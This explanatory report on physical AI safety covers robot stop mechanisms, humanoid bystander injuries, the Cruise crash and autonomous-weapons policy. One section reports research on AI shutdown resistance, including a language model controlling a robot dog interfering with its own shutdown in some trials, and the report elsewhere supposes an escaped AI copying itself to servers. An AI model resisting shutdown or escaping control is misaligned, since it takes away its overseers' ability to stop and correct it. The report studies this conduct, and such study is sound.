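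A person in the same room can see a child behind the sofa even if the robot has not detected them. Poor sensing is therefore a serious obstacle to control by software or from a distance, but much less of one for a person nearby who has a way to stop the machine.

### People who never agreed to take part

Unlike a chatbot's user, who has at least opened the program, a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the pavement has accepted no terms, received no instructions and probably doesn't know who operates it. European drone rules call such people "uninvolved". Perlo and colleagues note that national authorities often rely on drone pilots' own declarations that their flights pose little threat to uninvolved people.

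Other protections are hard to apply to robots. European data-protection law gives people the right to human intervention in certain decisions that a computer makes alone. That can work for a rejected loan, but Perlo and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone could appeal to a human during a physical encounter with a robot.

A machine that acts in the physical world is harder to control because the person in danger is often the first to notice the danger but usually has no means of stopping the machine. Bystanders' lack of consent is mostly a question of fairness, and it isn't specific to robots. Software also affects people who never chose it, including anyone whose bank uses an algorithm to refuse them credit, and ordinary cars have put unconsenting pedestrians at risk for more than a century. A pedestrian can at least see a robot coming and step aside, which a loan applicant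 can't do with an algorithm.

### Situations that nobody has tested

Calo cites software experts who consider it practically impossible to test even ordinary software completely, so robots are not unique in this respect either. But tests of a robot are much slower and more expensive. Suppose a developer wants to show that a household robot causes harm in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row would be

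$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

This falls below 5% only after about 30,000 runs. At one minute each, that is 500 hours of robot time without an accident, plus the work of resetting the kitchen after every run. A software company can run thousands of copies of a program at once. Robot developers can do the same in simulation, but the reality gap makes the results less reliable.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use, which is the harder part for a general-purpose robot. Alt and colleagues give the example of a kitchen with a child in it, where so many situations are possible that nobody has defined which changes are safe. Developers can't ethically stage many of the dangerous situations with a real child. Matching tests to later use is easier for cars because they stay on roads and most of their safety work is about avoiding collisions. A robot that helps someone wash has to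 touch the person, so its developers can't simply forbid contact.

Rare failures may be a bigger worry than frequent, visible ones. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that companies will have to fix the frequent ones because nobody would buy the robots otherwise. The paper's greater concern is robots that do very well in tests and then cause harm in a situation the tests left out. This seems right, and it fits the research on attention, since people stop watching a robot that fails only once a year.

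### How a body makes control easier

There are also good reasons to think a physical machine is easier to control, and advocates of robot safety concede some of them. Copying a program takes seconds and costs almost nothing, while building a second robot requires another set of motors, another battery and time in a factory. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might copy itself to a thousand servers, but it could not copy a robot arm that way. Alt and colleagues worry about robots that build other robots, but only as an extreme scenario.

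Robots are also easier to notice than software. Neighbours will see a machine that walks down the street, while a harmful program can run unnoticed for months on a rented server. Governments can make robots more visible still. Perlo and colleagues note that the United States requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude.

A robot's body is in one place and can move only so fast, which limits the danger it poses. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s can't reach anyone more than 90 metres away within the next minute, whatever its software does. A program with a network connection has no such limit on its reach. People can also fence a robot in or close a door, and it stops if nobody recharges it.

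Some physical limits hold even if the software is faulty or hostile, which makes them more dependable than most AI safety measures. A motor too weak to crush a finger is still too weak after an attack on the robot's planner. Perlo and colleagues accept that finite batteries, limited on-board computing and restricted movement reduce the risk to some extent and give designers more time, but they expect these limits to loosen as hardware improves.

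Robots are also still clumsy. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that today's most advanced AI systems could more easily persuade a person to do a job for them than do it with a robot.

However, a body can move control from the developer to whoever is standing next to the machine. A nurse, for example, may be able to switch off the robot in the room easily. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse a request or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A robot manufacturer may find this harder, because robots often compute on board, where a lost connection could otherwise leave them without guidance in the middle of a movement. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a large number of robots may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes.

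The two sides are mostly talking about different timescales. Within a few metres and a few seconds, a physical body makes control harder, because the harm may be permanent and a person may react too late. Over months and years, it makes control easier, because somebody has to build, deliver and recharge every machine, and regulators can see this happening.

### When an update removes the advantage

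Slow manufacturing protects people only until the robots are in place. A factory might need two years to build 10,000 household robots, but a software update could change the behaviour of all of them overnight. Perlo and colleagues consider these over-the-air updates a source of risk. They report that Chinese officials have announced rules for such updates in autonomous vehicles, because an update can conceal defects or contain bugs. An attacker who took over the update channel could control thousands of robots without building any.

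This requires the machines to run the same software and install updates without approval from anyone on site. A manufacturer can restore some of the delay by sending each update to 50 robots first and waiting a week before updating the rest. It can't sensibly stop updates altogether, because software fixes arrive the same way.

How much an update can change also depends on whether the robot's limits are in its hardware or its software. An update cannot enlarge a battery or strengthen a motor, but it can remove a limit that exists only in software. Suppose the robot in the table has motors capable of 3 m/s and software that limits it to 1.5 m/s. If an update removes that limit, a supervisor who takes 3 seconds to react will stop the robot after 11 metres instead of 5. If the motors can't exceed 1.5 m/s, the robot will still stop after 5 metres.

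## What happens when someone tries to stop a robot?

Switching a machine off makes it safe only if it can stay where it is without power. A robot vacuum can, but a walking robot has to sit down first, a drone has to land and a car has to brake, and all three need power to do so. Engineers call a condition in which people can leave a machine without it causing harm a "safe state", and many machines have to reach a suitable position before being off is a safe state.

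### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

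All three stop categories normally work well for a robot arm. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops. Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for protective pauses, such as when someone steps into the work area. The manual for one ABB arm gives category 0 as the default for an emergency stop but describes category 1 as preferable.

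Category 0 is attractive because it depends on very few parts working. A switch opens, and the motors lose power even if the software has crashed. But Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that a motor without power coasts to a stop if no outside force keeps it moving, and that the cut-off function is meant to prevent unintended starts, not to stop a motor. Gravity is one such force, so an arm without brakes would sag and might drop whatever it was lifting.

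The standard is about machinery, so applying its categories to a drone or a car is only an analogy, but it makes the differences easy to see:

| Machine | Cut power at once (0) | Stop, then cut power (1) | Stop and keep power (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes clamp the joints; the arm may leave its path | Stops on its path, then the brakes hold it | Holds its position and can resume |
| Two-legged robot | Falls over | Kneels or sits, then switches off | Stands, with its motors still working to keep it upright |
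| Drone in flight | Drops | Lands, then stops its rotors | Hovers until the battery runs low |
| Car in traffic | Keeps rolling until something brakes it | Brakes or pulls over, then switches off | Stands in the road, ready to move |

If the power to its motors were cut at 50 metres, a drone with rotors and no wings would fall for about three seconds and hit the ground at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Cutting power to a car's motor does little to stop the car, because stopping it depends on the brakes.

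The best choice also depends on where the machine is. A car that stops in its lane is fairly safe on a quiet street, but on a motorway a lorry may hit it from behind. Designers therefore often program driverless cars to keep driving briefly after a problem so that they can pull over.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Some humanoids are now heavy enough to be dangerous if they fall. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), and some models approach 200 pounds, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warns in the story that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

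Suppose such a robot is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a stiff plank. Its head reaches the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7\ \text{m/s}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. That is about 25 km/h. If the robot is already leaning by five degrees, the fall takes a little over a second. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and hips, so these figures are rough, but anyone standing next to it would have very little time to step away.

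One answer is to make the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This is a category 1 stop, and it works well if the legs, the balance sensors and the software that coordinates them are all working, which may not be the case after a fault. Neura's founder, David Reger, says in the Mint story that the 4NE1 tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding. If that fails, it collapses onto itself, so it still falls, but over a smaller area.

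Other companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and this weight near the floor keeps them upright even when the motors are off. These robots can make a category 0 stop much as a factory arm does. However, a wheeled base generally can't climb stairs, which was one of the reasons for building robots with legs, and robots that balance on two wheels still fall over without power.

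Existing safety standards leave a gap for mobile robots that have to balance. According to the original ISO proposal for a new standard, the rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude machines that have to balance. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it in mid-2026 as a committee draft under consultation, a fairly early stage. The panel expects to publish it by mid-2028, according to the Mint story. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that work on the corresponding German and European version began in March 2026.

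The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A remote-controlled humanoid dancing in a shopping centre is therefore outside its scope for both reasons, although such shows account for most of the injuries journalists reported in 2026. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

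### Injuries to bystanders in 2026

Most of the injuries in these reports happened when a robot's arm or leg made a programmed movement with a person in the way. None came from a 90 kg robot collapsing.

On 21 March, a humanoid in China's Shaanxi province struck a boy in the face as it spun with its arms out. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that handlers pulled the robot away, but it carried on with its programmed routine. The same month, a robot in Linyi hit a boy with its leg during a martial-arts sequence after he climbed over the safety cordon. 胡's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the rental company as saying the robot could not interrupt its movements in time once it had received the command.

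In October, a humanoid robot in Medellín, Colombia, hit the streamer Westcol on the back of the head and knocked him over, but did not seriously injure him. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026), a Chinese technology report, attributes the blow to a preset dance and poor sensing of nearby people. Later in the broadcast, the robot kicked in a glass display case, possibly because of an operator's mistake, then fell over, twitched and shut down.

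Two cases are less clear because the reports do not establish whether an operator was steering the robot at the time. In February, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre and collided with an older spectator, who was bruised. 星岛头条's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, reports that the shop denied any fault in the program. In June, a robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Urumqi. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) says that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly.

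In March, a robot in Macau frightened a woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment, although it never touched her, according to The Star's *Macau woman hospitalised after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). A person was operating the robot at the time.

The worst injury to come to light in 2026 happened in November 2025, at a science museum in Xiangyang. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei Science Museum* (2026) describes how a remote-controlled robot moved forward and kicked a five-year-old in the face. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. Before the case became widely known in late August, humanoid makers had told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by such a robot.

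Most of these machines are hard to classify as autonomous or teleoperated. A person started a fixed routine, and the robot carried it out without checking, or without checking well enough, whether anyone was in the way. This is closer to an old factory robot without its fence than to a vision-language-action model. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an investigation by the magazine China Newsweek, found no physical barrier around the robot in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. It also quotes an amusement-park manager as saying that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business.

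People also often had trouble stopping the robot. At a restaurant in Cupertino, California, an employee accidentally started a robot's energetic dance, and it knocked things off a table while staff tried to restrain it, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn’t go rogue* describes several employees wrestling with the robot while another used a phone, apparently looking for a way to stop it in an app. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that a robot kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands. He regained control only after picking the remote up. Zhou Di, an engineer, told Yicai that some emergency stops are in awkward places and some operators don't know how to use them.

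### The Cruise crash

Even a machine that stops at the right moment can do harm with its next move. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, and published both in January 2024. They describe the following sequence:

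1. On the evening of 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.
2. The Cruise car braked, but too late to lose much speed. It hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and came to a halt.
3. The software registered a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the car's side. A camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking a person there.
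4. The programmed response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane and pull over. The car set off again with the woman underneath it, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.
5. The car stopped for good when the abnormal motion of a wheel triggered a fault response. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is a sensible rule for most collisions, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Here the rule depended on identifying what the car had hit, and the sensors and software misidentified it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some impact and investigated before driving on.

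On 24 October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had relied on a video to show regulators the dragging instead of describing it. Poor internet connections had sometimes interrupted the playback.

### Whether a learning machine will allow a stop

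A stop can fail because of gravity, a misplaced button or a wrong classification, even if the machine does nothing to resist it. A robot might also learn to resist being stopped. If it is rewarded for every shirt it folds, it gets no reward while it is switched off, so training might favour actions that keep it running.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical model with one robot and one person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and having the robot off is worth 0. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know *U*.

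If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is worth the average of the better option in each case, and this is never less than the robot can get by choosing alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose a cleaning robot is about to throw away some papers. There is a 70% chance that they are rubbish, which makes throwing them away worth 10, and a 30% chance that they are somebody's notes, which makes it worth −20. Throwing them away at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to check is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the person stops the robot whenever the papers are notes. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

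The robot has less reason to wait when people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is still better than acting at once unless *e* is above 46%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so an error rate of 2% makes ignoring the person the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that the robot's incentive to wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's reliability.

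The robot's confidence also has to be justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a robot with a wrong model of people's preferences may lose the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The basic game also assumes that waiting is harmless, which is reasonable for a robot holding some papers, but not for one in the middle of a step, or for a car that covers several metres while its supervisor thinks. The person also has to know what "off" will do. Someone who doesn't realise that the robot will fall down the stairs can't properly weigh switching it off against letting it continue.

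*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a different danger, that a robot may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. In its example, a robot earns rewards for sorting boxes indoors and larger rewards for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses rewards each time, so it may learn to stay inside even in good weather. In the same way, a robot could learn to avoid the person who switches it off.

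They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it. One common method, Q-learning, already has this property. It estimates the value of each action by moving the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is a discount on later rewards and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of action *a′* in the next situation, *s′*. The formula uses the best available next action, even if a person forces the robot to take another one, so an interruption doesn't make the previous action look worse. A related method, SARSA, uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including forced ones. It therefore does learn from interruptions, but Orseau and Armstrong found a simple modification that prevents this.

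The proof assumes that interruptions change only the robot's actions and leave it enough freedom to keep exploring every situation. It describes behaviour after unlimited learning, so it offers little assurance about an 80 kg robot that is still early in its learning. It also doesn't directly cover models such as π0.7, which learn mainly by imitating recordings.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. In the paper's simulations, instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

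The resistance may come from a misunderstanding. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test in a software environment and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was mistakenly trying to finish what it treated as the main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. This is good evidence against a survival drive in that test, but a robot that resists because of a misunderstanding can be just as dangerous to the person trying to stop it.

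### A stop outside the model's reach

The most direct way to handle a robot that interferes with being stopped is a stop mechanism that bypasses the model. An emergency button can open a switch between the battery and the motors. If no software can close that switch again, the motors stay off regardless of the model's training and instructions. The button also has to be out of reach of the robot's limbs, as the engineer who lost his remote control found out. It stops only one machine, so a swarm needs an additional stop mechanism.

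But a switch of this kind cuts power immediately (a category 0 stop), so a humanoid will fall over whether or not its software was following commands. To kneel first, the robot needs power and a working controller, both of which the switch is meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is a separate controller with a timer. The button starts a fixed kneeling routine, and the switch cuts power after, say, two seconds, even if the robot is still standing. The model can't extend the deadline. A robot that ignores the routine and keeps walking at 1.5 m/s will cover three metres before it loses power and falls.

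The right delay depends on the machine, and for some it is very long. A drone that descends at 3 m/s from a height of 50 metres needs about 17 seconds to land. With a two-second timer, it would lose power at 44 metres.

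## How much autonomy do armed forces give to weapons?

Stopping an attack drone means calling off its strike, whereas a delivery drone has to be landed safely. The operator can call off the strike only while the drone still receives radio signals. But armed forces want weapons that keep working when the enemy blocks those signals, and once a weapon no longer needs its operator, the operator may be unable to recall it.

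The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. A drone that takes off, navigates and recognises tanks by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses which tank to attack. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

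### The steps of an attack

Armed forces call the sequence from spotting a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Splitting it into five steps makes it easier to see which parts machines have taken over. The most detailed account is of Ukraine, in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The table summarises its findings, which cover the war up to about the start of 2025.

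| Step | Example | Who did it in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Something is moving behind the trees | Increasingly software, which searches drone footage, sound recordings and messages |
| Identify | It is a tank | People, helped on some drones by software that recognises equipment |
| Choose | Attack the tank and leave the lorry beside it | People |
| Approve | The attack is lawful and worth making | People |
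| Strike | The drone flies into the tank | People steered most drones; software steered some on the final approach |

The pilot of a small drone may choose and approve a target in a single moment, by marking a vehicle on a screen and pressing a button. In a planned air strike, analysts might propose the target and a commander might approve it hours later.

The law of armed conflict applies most directly to these two steps. Attackers have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Software that recognises a tank helps with the first duty, but it doesn't weigh the value of destroying the tank against the danger to a family in the house next door.

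People can still make every decision in an attack that uses only machines. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated all the machines remotely.

### Guidance on the final approach

Ukraine relies heavily on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone has to steer until impact. On a drone with terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target and software steers the rest of the way.

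CSIS reports that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each attempt has the same chance of success, one hit takes an average of five to ten drones without the software and fewer than two with it. This roughly matches the study's own estimate of eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it. Pilots also need much less training, in some cases as little as half an hour.

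The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The same study describes the strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits its percentages only if the starting rate was close to 20%. The evidence comes largely from interviews, some with companies that make the software, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. The technology was also still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

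Even if the figures are right, they only measure how often a drone reaches the target someone chose, not whether that person chose well. According to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the operator to be making the decision to attack as long as the operator selects the target and orders the strike. By that standard, terminal guidance does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

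### How jamming moves the decision

An FPV pilot needs one radio link for video and another for commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and when the drone is close to the jammer, the noise drowns out the pilot's signal. Jammers often stand near the things they protect, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when steering matters most. A cable between pilot and drone avoids the problem, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

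Terminal guidance is the other common answer, and it lets a person choose the target if the drone's software can recognise it from outside the jammer's range. If a jammer protects a tank out to 500 metres and the software can recognise the tank from a kilometre away, the pilot can mark it before losing contact, and the drone flies the last 500 metres alone. With a recognition range of only 300 metres, the pilot would lose contact before marking it. CSIS reports that recognition ranges in combat grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two in good conditions. Better software has therefore probably made it easier for people to keep choosing the targets.

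This stops working if the jamming extends beyond the useful range of the drone's camera. Against a jammer that covers five kilometres, a commander can keep the drone at home or send it to an area with instructions to attack any tank it finds there. A drone used in the second way is an autonomous weapon. An army could end up using such weapons because jammers improved, without ever deciding that machines should choose targets.

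Jamming also prevents recall, even when a person has chosen the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and nobody can call it off during that time. Al Bayan reports the ICRC's warning that a fighter's legal status can change within seconds. Someone who drops a weapon and surrenders is protected from attack, but recognising a surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context. Software that follows the outline of a vehicle would miss the gesture. This danger exists in practice. The CSIS study quotes a Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered.

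The study concluded that weapons in the war were not yet fully autonomous, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. By late 2026 this had become harder to judge from outside. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities operating under differing degrees of human oversight in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International refers to growing reports that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons. But Anews cautions that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. There also seem to be no newer public hit rates to compare with those from 2025.

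### What the US directive requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes has arguably exercised such judgment, even if nobody approves each interception. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" and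 a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The directive also requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Operators need a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

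An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. A software update can trigger a new review if it changes the algorithms or intended targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. In principle, this is a useful safeguard against the problem of overnight updates.

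Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers defensive systems that attack objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Suppose radar detects ten missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 m/s. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so a person who had to approve each interception would have five seconds per missile, even if the interceptors needed no time to fly. Requiring individual approval would probably get the crew killed. The exemption seems reasonable, particularly because it doesn't cover weapons that target people.

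Another exemption, for semi-autonomous weapons, is easier to abuse. These weapons need no senior review if the military does not *intend* them to work autonomously in any mode. Two drones with identical software could therefore face different review requirements because their instructions for use differ. A military could also change those instructions faster than it could rebuild the drone, although the directive would then require a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people still disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

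Outsiders can't easily check how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

### American policy in 2026

In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. Humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop instead of in it. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint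 force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast and does not authorise the use of such systems now. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law. A Pentagon official, asked about it, told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons does not necessarily contradict this, because such weapons need not use AI and the official did not define "critical". But the official was describing current practice, and the directive would permit practices that differ from it.

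On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervision than to approval in advance. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon seems not to have published a revision, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy.

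Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he argued that weaker reviews could lead to accidents involving American troops or civilians in allied countries. Even a government that cared only about military advantage would have reason to worry about such accidents. An allied government might respond by closing its bases to US forces, and an enemy who understood this could deliberately trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident.

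The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of the existing policy into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill would require ways for operators to intervene in or stop an attack, manual controls, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It adds that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In late November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

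The Pentagon is reorganising to field such systems faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October. The president can create a command under existing law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The command's approved mission is mostly to build and adapt cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and it does not specify how many of their attacks a person will approve.

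The companies that supply the AI can also try to set limits on its use. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, refused to remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The June memorandum also instructs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on. Without this rule, a supplier could switch off a weapon during a battle, but the rule also prevents the developer from serving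 as a last safeguard if the weapon behaves in unintended ways.

### The arguments over a treaty

The ICRC is mainly concerned that people may be unable to predict and limit what an autonomous weapon does. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those with unpredictable effects. For all others, it proposes limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and requiring an effective way to deactivate the weapon.

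Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition jointly warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons if states do not prohibit those that target people.

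The United States, Russia and Israel hold that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. They are right that this law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. At the previous review conference in 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, but few states supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

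Armed forces also want these weapons for practical reasons. One is speed, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Another is precision. The June memorandum says AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". For Ukraine, the most pressing reason is a shortage of people. CSIS reports that Ukrainian officials regard replacing soldiers in direct combat as an existential necessity because Russia's forces are much larger. Soldiers also become worse at recognising targets when they are tired or frightened.

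The argument from speed is strong for missile defence, where the targets are objects and delay might be fatal. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts individual people over several hours. The argument from precision fails to distinguish accurate aim from correct identification of the target. A drone that reliably hits the vehicle it is aiming at will not hit the house next door, but if its software has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier, better aim makes it more likely to hit the bus.

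Much of the legal disagreement is about whether a commander can make the necessary judgments in advance. If a weapon operates for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea and attacks only missiles, a commander can probably foresee everything that matters. If it searches a town for armed men for six hours, the facts will have changed long before it fires. The existing rules apply in both cases, but they don't specify how long or how wide a search may be, which a treaty could do.

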